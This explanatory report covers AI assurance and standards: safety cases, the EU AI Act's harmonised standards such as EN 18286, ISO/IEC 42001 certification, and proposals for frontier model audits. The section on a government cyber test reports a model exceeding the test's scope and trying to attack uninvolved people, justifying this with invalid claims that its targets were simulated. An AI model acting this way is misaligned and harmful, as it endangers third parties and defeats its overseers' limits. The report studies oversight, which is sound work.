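Makers of automated vehicles rely more on a structured argument that connects the evidence. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case, which starts with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. It does not set a maximum crash rate. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, also uses assurance arguments, and a draft from ISO explains how it relates to ISO 26262, the sector's main functional safety standard. A safety case for the X-ray software might start with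 the claim that radiologists who use it miss fewer cancers, supported by claims about the model, the hospitals' scanners and the radiologists' behaviour. An assessor could then easily see if the claim about behaviour rested on a study of eight volunteers, which is easy to miss when reading separate certificates. But the company writes the argument and may leave out whatever it has not thought of, so a good independent assessor has to look for missing claims as well as weak evidence. Medicine has begun to borrow from this approach. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Sculpting complex safety data*, the draft of BS 30440 referred to AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about machine learning in autonomous systems.

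## The EU AI Act: standards that carry legal weight

Since 1985, the EU has written many product laws as essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, according to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. Makers of medical devices have used these standards for decades. The AI Act extends this method to fields with little experience of it, such as hiring and credit scoring.

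Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, scoring people for credit and identifying people by their faces. Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo third-party assessment.

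If the supplier of the retailer's CV-ranking tool wants to sell it in Germany, Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act require the supplier to manage the tool's risks, use suitable data, keep logs, give customers instructions, make human oversight possible and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires a quality management system. The Act gives no figure for appropriate accuracy or test for measuring it. The EU expects harmonised standards to supply that detail.

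### From a request to a presumption of conformity

A standard gains legal effect in five steps:

1. The Commission sends the European standards bodies a request that names the parts of the law to cover and sets a deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* explains that representatives of EU governments must approve the request and the standards bodies must accept it.
2. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the text. Seven Commission officials have observer status there. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they do not write the standards or vote on them.
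3. National standards bodies collect public comments on the draft, and CEN and CENELEC's members later hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission assesses whether the finished standard meets the request and reflects the law.
5. If it does, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. From then on, Article 40 gives anyone who meets the standard a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers.

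The presumption affects who has to prove what. Suppose a German authority investigates the CV tool. If the supplier meets a cited standard on data, the authority must assume that the supplier has fulfilled the data duties the standard covers unless it can show otherwise. If the supplier uses its own method, the supplier must show that the method satisfies the Act. Both routes are legal, but following the standard is safer for the supplier. The presumption applies only to the duties the standard covers, so meeting a standard on logging doesn't help a supplier if the authority asks about bias.

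The Commission's assessment is the main public check on a text that private bodies wrote. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how standards bodies develop them. The Commission uses a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

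About a dozen officials applied this checklist to all the AI drafts in February 2025. They found problems with the drafts' amount of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can still object to it. The Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

Under Article 41, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if a standard is late, does not comply with the request or deals inadequately with fundamental rights. Under a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Commission should first consider whether a delay is due to the standard's technical complexity. Like harmonised standards, common specifications give a presumption of conformity, and a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

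In February 2026 the Commission was concerned about delays but had no plans to write common specifications. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and said it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were inadequate. Its caution is understandable, since it would need much of the same technical expertise that JTC 21 already has. But it left providers with no official alternative that carried a presumption of conformity.

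### EN 18286, the first standard to complete the process

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first AI Act standard to complete all five steps. The original deadline for the AI standards was April 2025, according to Council of the European Union slides. The later dates in the table come from CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025), the standards retailer iTeh and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

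| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests AI standards, before the Act is final |
| Second quarter of 2025 | The Commission replaces the request to match the final Act |
| 30 October 2025 | CEN submits the draft of EN 18286 to public enquiry |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The standard takes legal effect after the Official Journal publishes Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 |

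The process took almost 41 months from the first request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as a clearer route to conformity with the Act, "especially Article 17". The standard applies to providers in any sector.

CEN and CENELEC revised the clauses before publication, but the October 2025 draft shows the approach. It states that quality "can be understood as compliance" with the Act's requirements for providers. The supplier of the CV tool would therefore start with its legal duties and build procedures to fulfil them. The table lists some of the draft's main subjects.

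| Subject in the draft | What the provider does | Example for the CV tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulatory strategy | Identifies the legal requirements and plans how to meet them | A list of duties, with a named person for each |
| Design and testing | Controls development, then verifies and validates the system | Tests on the kinds of applicants that customers will rank |
| Data management | Controls the data behind the system | A record of which employers' hiring decisions trained it |
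| Supply chain | Manages what other companies provide | A contract with the developer of the underlying language model |
| Changes | Assesses the effects of changing the system | A review before replacing that language model |
| Monitoring after sale | Collects evidence on how the system works in use | Regular checks of the shortlists that customers get |
| Serious incidents | Reports them | A procedure for notifying the authorities |

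The draft has an annex on consulting people about their fundamental rights, which could lead the supplier to ask job applicants or a trade union about the tool. But the annex is informative, so the supplier could ignore its advice and still conform.

The Commission's checklist says that requirements should preferably apply to products rather than to a company's competence or resources, but the draft of EN 18286 has clauses on both. This conflict is hard to avoid because Article 17 itself requires an organisation to have procedures. It also means that the first AI standard with legal effect in the EU is a management system standard. Someone who checks a supplier against EN 18286, like an auditor working from ISO/IEC 42001, can confirm that the supplier tested the CV tool without learning whether the tool ranks people well.

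By contrast, EN 18286 ties the company's procedures to outside requirements. An auditor who finds that the supplier has set a lax limit can ask how it satisfies the Act. For now the auditor has little to compare the answer with, because the standards that should explain the Act's requirements on data, bias and accuracy are unfinished.

A 2026 amendment to the Act extended a simplified form of quality management from the very smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones. If the CV tool comes from a company with 60 employees, its buyers may therefore see a simpler quality management system than they would expect from a large supplier.

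### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could cover Article 17, which would have saved the EU time. It decided that the standard was unsuitable because its concept of risk and the purpose of its management system differ from the Act's.

Like ISO 14971, the AI Act defines risk in terms of harm, specifically harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The general AI standards instead relate risk to the organisation's own objectives. Suppose the CV tool wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants who have taken a career break. The supplier might lose few customers and reasonably treat this as a small risk to its sales. Under the Act, it has to consider how the error affects those applicants, including whether it discriminates against women, who take more career breaks than men to care for children.

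ISO/IEC 42001 requires the supplier to assess effects on applicants too, but the supplier can decide which risks to accept and which products to cover. Article 17 applies to the provider of any high-risk system, so a certificate that didn't cover the CV tool would not help the supplier show that it complies.

A supplier certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can still reuse some of its procedures, and an annex to the October 2025 draft shows which ones by matching the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. But buyers could easily confuse the legal status of the two. ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026, yet a European standard gives a presumption of conformity with a law only if the Official Journal cites it for that law. A salesperson would therefore be wrong to tell the retailer that "European standard EN ISO/IEC 42001" proves compliance with the AI Act.

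BSI remains a member of CEN, so EN 18286 should become a British national standard too. In Britain it would be as voluntary as the standards in the UK's three layers, because the UK has no AI Act for it to support.

### The standards that JTC 21 has yet to finish

The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 under development. Its examples of published documents include only one of the main standards for high-risk systems, EN 18286. The other main standards, shown here with their draft numbers, deal more directly with the AI system.

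| Subject | Article of the Act | Draft | What it could settle for the CV tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | How to decide whether the remaining risk to applicants is acceptable |
| Quality and governance of data | 10 | prEN 18284 | Whether past hiring decisions are suitable training data |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | Which groups and measures to compare |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | prEN 18229-1 | What a recruiter can see and override |
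| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | How to test the ranking, and on whom |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | How to resist a CV with hidden instructions to the model |

The order in which these standards appear matters for assurance. A quality management standard is probably the easiest to agree on, because committees can borrow from ISO 9001 and earlier systems. A standard on bias has to deal with conflicts between measures of fairness, which led ISO and IEC to let each organisation choose its own measure. If JTC 21 does the same, the standard may fail the Commission's test that it leave no room for arbitrary choices, but if JTC 21 prescribes a measure, some users will object that it is wrong for their kind of decision.

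CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work in October 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, they aimed to deliver the standards by the fourth quarter of 2026 and allowed a draft to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote. EN 18286 went through a formal vote anyway.

### How late standards delayed the law

The Act's duties for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 three weeks before that date, but the standard gained legal effect ten weeks after the date. A supplier that had waited for a full set of harmonised standards would have had none to use on 2 August.

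The EU therefore postponed the duties through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annex III uses, such as CV ranking and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
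| AI in Annex I products, such as X-ray software | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the regulation's recitals, the delay was due partly to standards and partly to member states, which had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements the Act requires. Together, these problems had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected.

Legally, the Act could have taken effect without harmonised standards. A supplier can comply without them, and courts can interpret "appropriate" accuracy as they do many other vague terms. But a small supplier would have had to guess what authorities in 27 countries might accept, and those authorities might have disagreed. The postponement spared companies that uncertainty, but it means job applicants have to wait another 16 months for the Act's protections.

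The episode also shows that voluntary standards can affect the law before they have any legal force. Nobody had to follow JTC 21's drafts in 2025, but their lateness helped persuade legislators to move the date. The new dates are fixed, so further delays in JTC 21 would not automatically postpone the duties again, but they would give industry the same argument for another amendment.

Some systems may escape the duties for much longer. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. The supplier of the CV tool therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and then argue that each later change to the model is minor. This makes its record of changes, which EN 18286 covers, important evidence for an authority.

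### AI inside products that already have their own rules

The X-ray company from the earlier example would have to satisfy both medical device law and the AI Act if it sold its software in the EU. Industry complained that the Act and product laws duplicated each other, and the amending regulation addressed this differently for different products.

Medical devices stay in Section A of Annex I, which means that the AI Act applies to them directly. The regulation tries to reduce the overlap:

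- The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equal or better protection, so that makers can skip the matching duty in the AI Act. This must not lower the overall level of protection.
- The company can add the Act's quality management requirements to the system it already runs for medical devices. The draft of EN 18286 gives ISO 13485 as an example and does not require a separate system.
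- The Commission should request further standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of particular product laws.

The X-ray company could then keep one quality system and one set of procedures for handling a missed cancer. It would still need to address matters that device law covers less explicitly, such as bias in its training data. How much duplication remains will depend mainly on what the Commission decides in 2027.

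Legislators moved machinery to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of an industrial robot, for example, will therefore deal mainly with machinery regulators. Until machinery has its own AI standards, however, manufacturers can use those cited under the AI Act to obtain a presumption of conformity under the machinery rules.

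### When a provider may assess itself

For most Annex III uses, the law does not require an outsider to check a high-risk AI system before it goes on sale. The supplier of the CV tool checks its own quality system and technical documents, signs a declaration of conformity, registers the tool in an EU database and applies the CE mark. In ISO/IEC 17000 terms, this is a first-party declaration. A retailer that sees the CE mark can conclude that the supplier has taken legal responsibility for the claim, but not that anyone independent has examined the tool.

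| System | Who assesses it before sale | Effect of harmonised standards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CV ranking, credit scoring and other Annex III uses apart from biometrics | The provider | They support the provider's own declaration |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, such as remote face recognition | A notified body, or the provider if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover the requirements | They can remove the need for an outside assessor |
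| X-ray software and similar medical devices | A notified body under device law, which also considers the AI Act's requirements | They give the notified body criteria |
| Other Section A products whose own law offers a choice | A notified body, or the maker if it uses harmonised standards | They can remove the need for an outside assessor |

The rule for biometrics is the clearest example of standards replacing third-party assessment. A company that sells face recognition to shopping centres needs a notified body if it uses its own methods, but may assess itself if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards. EN 18286 is not enough for self-assessment, because the company would also need standards for Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the system. Until the Official Journal cites those standards, or the Commission writes common specifications, the company needs a notified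 body. Finishing the standards will therefore reduce the independent assessment that the law requires for biometrics.

This arrangement makes sense when a standard is so specific that anyone who follows it gets the same result, as with a load test for a table, but much less sense when the standard calls for judgement. A face recognition company could choose test photographs taken in good light, report a low error rate and sincerely believe it had followed the standard. A notified body could ask for photographs from a real shopping centre. Under the Act, it can also obtain the company's training and test data, and it must run its own tests if the company's tests do not satisfy it.

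The Act's drafters limited third-party assessment partly because professional certifiers had little experience with high-risk AI. Notified bodies are still a bottleneck. Under certain conditions, the amending regulation lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the Act's duties for those products apply. To continue, these bodies will need a designation under the AI Act. The regulation makes this easier through a single application and a list of codes for the kinds of AI each body is competent to assess.

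New York and the EU therefore check the same hiring tool in nearly opposite ways. New York requires an independent auditor to calculate a few impact ratios, but sets no limit on them and requires little else. The EU will require the supplier to address data, risk, oversight and accuracy, but lets the supplier judge its own work before sale. Authorities can investigate afterwards, and a supplier that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is a far stronger threat than New York's $1,500 a day. But New York's experience suggests that many violations can go unnoticed unless someone looks for them.

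A provider can still choose to hire an outside assessor, and the retailer could require one in its contract. The assessor could then use EN 18286, whose criteria are closer to the Act than those of ISO/IEC 42001.

### Who sits on the committee

Who writes a standard matters more once it has legal effect. A committee that decides how to measure bias in hiring also partly decides which applicants are protected. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was failing to make standard-setting open and accountable. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September (*How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

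Corporate Europe Observatory argued that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

The Commission replied that industry has the technical expertise and is the main user of the standards, so it must play a central role. The Commission also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

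This figure is inconclusive. The Commission holds no official statistics, and the full results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, where each expert's only listed affiliation is the national body that appointed them. "Independents" could include consultants with industry clients, which is why the complaint asked for their names. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because a large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years, while a charity may send someone to only a few.

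Other evidence suggests that outsiders have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286 and is drafting the risk management standard. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. ANEC, the European consumer body for standardisation, has experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, including AI. Even so, the Commission acknowledges that such organisations struggle with long processes, the cost of taking part and fragmented participation at national level.

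ANEC itself is positive about EN 18286, saying in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it contributed from the beginning and expects stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. ANEC is not neutral, because it helped to write the standard, but its statement does count against the claim that industry shut consumers out. Whether consumers see these safeguards will depend more on the standards for data, bias and accuracy.

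The Commission declined to apply to JTC 21 the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that this would exclude engineers from AI companies and deprive JTC 21 of knowledge it needs. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest but a weaker one against the request for disclosure, because an engineer from a company that sells hiring software could publish that affiliation and keep their seat.

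### Who can read the standards

Standards bodies hold copyright in their standards and sell them. The sales help fund the work, but a job applicant may have to pay to find out what the supplier of a CV tool had to do. In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because their legal effects make them part of EU law and people should have free access to the law.

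The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only after they are cited in the Official Journal. By that reasoning, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 since October 2026, while the draft standard on bias remains confidential except during its public enquiry. The Commission also argued that it must refuse access to minutes and drafting papers because disclosing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

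The court's ruling does not clearly support that last step. The European Ombudsman pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. These documents could be useful even to someone who had the finished standard. If a draft on bias contained a limit on differences between groups and the final text did not, the minutes might show who objected and why.

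In a reply that the Commission attached to its own, CEN and CENELEC relied on their internal rules, under which working documents should stay within the participating bodies, but anyone can comment on a draft through a national standards body during the public enquiry. They also pointed to efforts beyond their usual practice, including a public website for JTC 21 and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. These help people follow the work but do not show which company's expert proposed a particular clause.

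The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the outcome two days later. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, had reviewed the standards meaningfully, and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make standards bodies more open, and suggested how. The headline of the European Ombudsman's announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), stresses these suggestions and could give the impression that the complaint had succeeded.

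The decision lets CEN and CENELEC keep their minutes private while JTC 21 works on the more contentious standards. If the committee uses its option to skip the formal vote on the bias standard, the public enquiry will be the last chance for people outside the committee to formally request changes before publication.

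## General-purpose models: what the layers leave uncovered

Hiring laws, medical device standards and the EU's high-risk rules are all written for particular uses of AI, but general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots, are not designed for any single use. One model might rank CVs for a retailer, contact a lender's late payers and draft reports for a radiologist, and its developer may never learn about any of these uses.

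In the UK's scheme, the FCA can question the lender about its chatbot, and the MHRA can question the company that sells the report-drafting software. But no regulator in Layer 3 is responsible for the model itself, since the 2023 white paper accepted that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. Each regulator sees one product at a time, from a company that may know little about how the developer trained the model. A fault in the model could affect all three products at once.

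Layer 2 is of limited help because parts of its standards on bias and transparency do not suit general chatbots. Layer 1 fits best because a model developer, like any other organisation, can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has one.

### What Anthropic's certificate covers

Anthropic (2025) announced the certificate on 13 January 2025. Schellman, the certifier, had ANAB accreditation but did not yet have to meet ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers.

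The certificate appears to be current, and its three years should run until about January 2028 if Anthropic passes its surveillance audits. Anthropic still listed it in July 2026, and it was in a public registry on 1 December 2026. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives 21 October 2025 as the date the entry was created or renewed, which does not show when an auditor last visited.

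The scope is less clear. Anthropic's list of credentials concerns commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Anthropic directs users of its consumer products to a different page. The list does not define the certificate's scope. To find out whether the scope includes, for example, a model given to an outside tester before release, a customer would need to read the certificate itself, which Anthropic makes available through its Trust Center.

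Anthropic described the certificate as independent validation of its framework for managing AI risks, which it said included "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". Schellman's auditors only had to check that Anthropic had such a process and followed it, though a reader could easily think they had confirmed that Claude behaves as intended.

### A model's conduct in a government test

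In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within DSIT, tested the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm but calls the incident serious.

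The rate of nine in 43 (21%) does not estimate how often customers would see such conduct, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off.

AISI's researchers then studied the model in simulated versions of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. These problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

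Schellman's certificate covered Anthropic's management system, not its models, so none of this shows that Schellman was wrong to issue it. The certificate was also about 18 months old, but even in a surveillance audit the week before the test, ISO/IEC 42001 would not have required the auditors to put Mythos 5 in a situation like this one and see what it did.

The certificate has more bearing on how Anthropic managed outside testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier security work had missed third-party evaluations, and reports that the company has since asked outside testers to commit to practices it drew up. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could have found this gap beforehand by asking who watches a model while an outside tester is running it, since the standard has a control on allocating responsibilities between an organisation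 and its partners. Certifiers normally keep audit reports confidential, so a customer can't tell whether Schellman asked this question.

The next surveillance audit should cover Anthropic's response. If Anthropic keeps its certificate, a customer could reasonably infer that the company looked for the cause, made corrections and checked whether they worked, but not that the next model will stay within the limits of a test. Checking that requires running the model, as AISI did. But AISI is not a regulator, and it had no agreed standard for deciding whether nine runs out of 43 was a pass or a fail.

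### Five attempts to fill the gap

Governments, standards bodies and researchers are working on rules and methods for testing models directly. The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers "frontier" systems, those no more than a year behind the most capable.

| Arrangement | Legal status | Who assesses | Access to the model | How far it has got |
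| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary, but helps show compliance with binding duties | The provider and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Must be adequate for the evaluation | Published July 2025 |
| NIST's guidance on testing and agents | Voluntary | Whoever runs the test | Gives no right of access | Draft on benchmark tests in January 2026; initiative on agents from February 2026 |
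| ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI | Voluntary | Whoever runs the test | Gives no right of access | Overview published in 2025, with more specific parts planned |
| Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot | Voluntary | Specialist testing firms | Agreed between the tester and the company | Finished in 2025; a permanent "sandbox" followed |
| Frontier audits | A proposal without legal force | Independent auditors | Rises with the level of assurance | Early pilots at the lowest level |

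### The EU's code of practice

The EU has gone furthest in regulating general-purpose models by law. The AI Act sets separate duties for these models, which began to apply in August 2025. The harmonised standards that JTC 21 is writing for high-risk systems do not cover those duties. The strictest duties are for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

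The code explains how to do this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A provider can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only the standard would bring a presumption of conformity. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, so companies have reason to take even a voluntary code seriously.

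Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory's own teams and qualified, independent outsiders both evaluate the model. There are two main exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without an outside evaluation if it searched early but found no qualified evaluator, though it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the company should give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards.

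The second exception is understandable while few organisations can do this work, but it gives companies less reason to look for a qualified evaluator. The code does not require accreditation, so the company first judges who is qualified. It also chooses the evaluator, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. However, signatories send the Commission a report on each model, so its officials can question a thin evaluation, whereas a customer relying on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate usually sees only the certificate.

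The European Commission has begun to explain what some of the commitments mean in practice. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The code divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and the report provides a checklist for allocating them. An assessor could use the checklist straight away. But like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers who does what inside the organisation, and an assessor who ticked every item would still not know how the model behaves.

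### Test methods from NIST, ISO and IEC, and Singapore

NIST works on AI testing through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its January 2026 draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers how to choose a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks), run it and report the result. In February NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), including standards for their security and for how other systems identify them. Benchmarks work well for questions such as whether a model can solve a kind of problem, but less well for agents, whose behaviour depends on what they encounter during a task. The worst run in AISI's test happened because the model could reach people outside the exercise, and a list of questions would not have revealed this problem.

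The main project in ISO and IEC's joint AI committee is the 42119 series. Its overview, a Technical Specification, adapts established software testing methods to AI. Other planned parts cover red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and the quality of systems that generate text from prompts. These could give evaluators a common vocabulary and procedure, but evaluators would still need access from the company and a limit on acceptable results set elsewhere.

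In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the government's media and technology regulator began pairing companies that used generative AI with specialist testers. Eventually 17 companies and 16 testers took part. They tested finished applications, such as a hospital's tool for summarising records, rather than the underlying models. The testers found that ready-made test data rarely suited the application and that they often had to check the application's intermediate steps as well as its final answers. They also used language models to grade the outputs, which saved time but needed human checks.

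This approach helps the retailer learn how its CV tool handles its own applicants. It is less useful for finding faults that the tool shares with the lender's and the hospital's. If 100 companies each paid for a test of their own application, the model's developer might be the only one with all the results, and only if every company sent theirs.

### Frontier audits and levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the developer as a whole, including models it uses internally, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions about safety. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one part and draws a conclusion about the rest. For example, auditors who test a model only in a chat window, where it refuses harmful requests, would miss any harm it might cause when another program lets it take hundreds of actions in a row.

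They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers of an audit know how much it could have found. The last column gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they do with it | When it would be feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with some internal information | Run their own tests for dangerous capabilities | Already |
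| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Parts of the system's internals, past incidents and staff in several departments | Repeat a sample of the company's own tests | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages | Review major decisions as the company makes them | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All risk-relevant systems and sites, with short-notice inspections | Look for deliberate deception | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

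Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-2 includes two checks that older schemes lacked. Auditors repeat some of the company's tests, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated pollution readings. They also check that customers get the same model that was audited, which would make it harder for a company to show auditors one product and sell another, as PIP did with its implants.

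An AAL-1 audit might well have missed the conduct that AISI saw, because a few weeks of testing for dangerous capabilities does not have to include a task that could lead the model to exceed its limits. An AAL-2 audit would have had a better chance of finding it, since the auditors would see records of earlier incidents and could ask how the company supervises outside tests. Neither level sets a passing standard for the model's conduct.

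Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they would benefit from more demand for audits. But the proposal would also subject such organisations to stricter rules, including accreditation, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, and oversight by an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

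For now, companies mostly set the terms. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate separate incidents in which a misconfigured test had connected Anthropic's models to the internet. METR gets transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and can talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. This resembles the access in AAL-2, although METR is investigating particular incidents rather than auditing the whole company. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, so Anthropic could end the investigation before METR thought it was finished. Nothing suggests that Anthropic intends to, but a standard contract could remove the option.

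The United States has encouraged such arrangements without defining them. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies therefore face no legal penalty if the outside assessment they promised is poor.

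### Whether standards would come too early

Some people think it is too soon to standardise any of this. According to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A new ISO or IEC standard takes years to write. AISI's own test is an example of the danger. At the time, AISI gave models internet access as standard in its cyber tests, but it has since stopped. A committee that wrote down leading practice in spring 2026 might have recommended the arrangement that went wrong in July.

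If a standard specified a fixed set of test tasks, developers could also train their models on them, deliberately or not, and a good score would mean less each year. A certificate based on the test could reassure customers long after evaluators had stopped trusting the test. DSIT had a similar worry about certifying assurance methods before experts agree on them.

The opposing view is that evaluators will otherwise each set their own requirements. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could then keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which certifies Anthropic, so this is partly an argument for the firm's own business. But the concern extends beyond certifiers. In *We Need An Independent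 AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists similarly complains that safety claims still rest on tests by the companies or by assessors they select, and proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators.

Waiting is risky too. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do. If the law requires an audit before anyone agrees on what one involves, the cheapest version could become the norm. Something similar happened in New York, where an audit can satisfy Local Law 144 but provide little information about who gets hired.

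Private schemes are already filling this gap. Desai describes a joint offering from the American accountants' body AICPA and the insurance start-up AIUC. It combines an established audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. For models that change every few months, quarterly tests are much more suitable than ISO/IEC 42001's annual visits. However, the scheme's owners can choose the tests and the pass mark without the votes and public comments that an ISO standard goes through.

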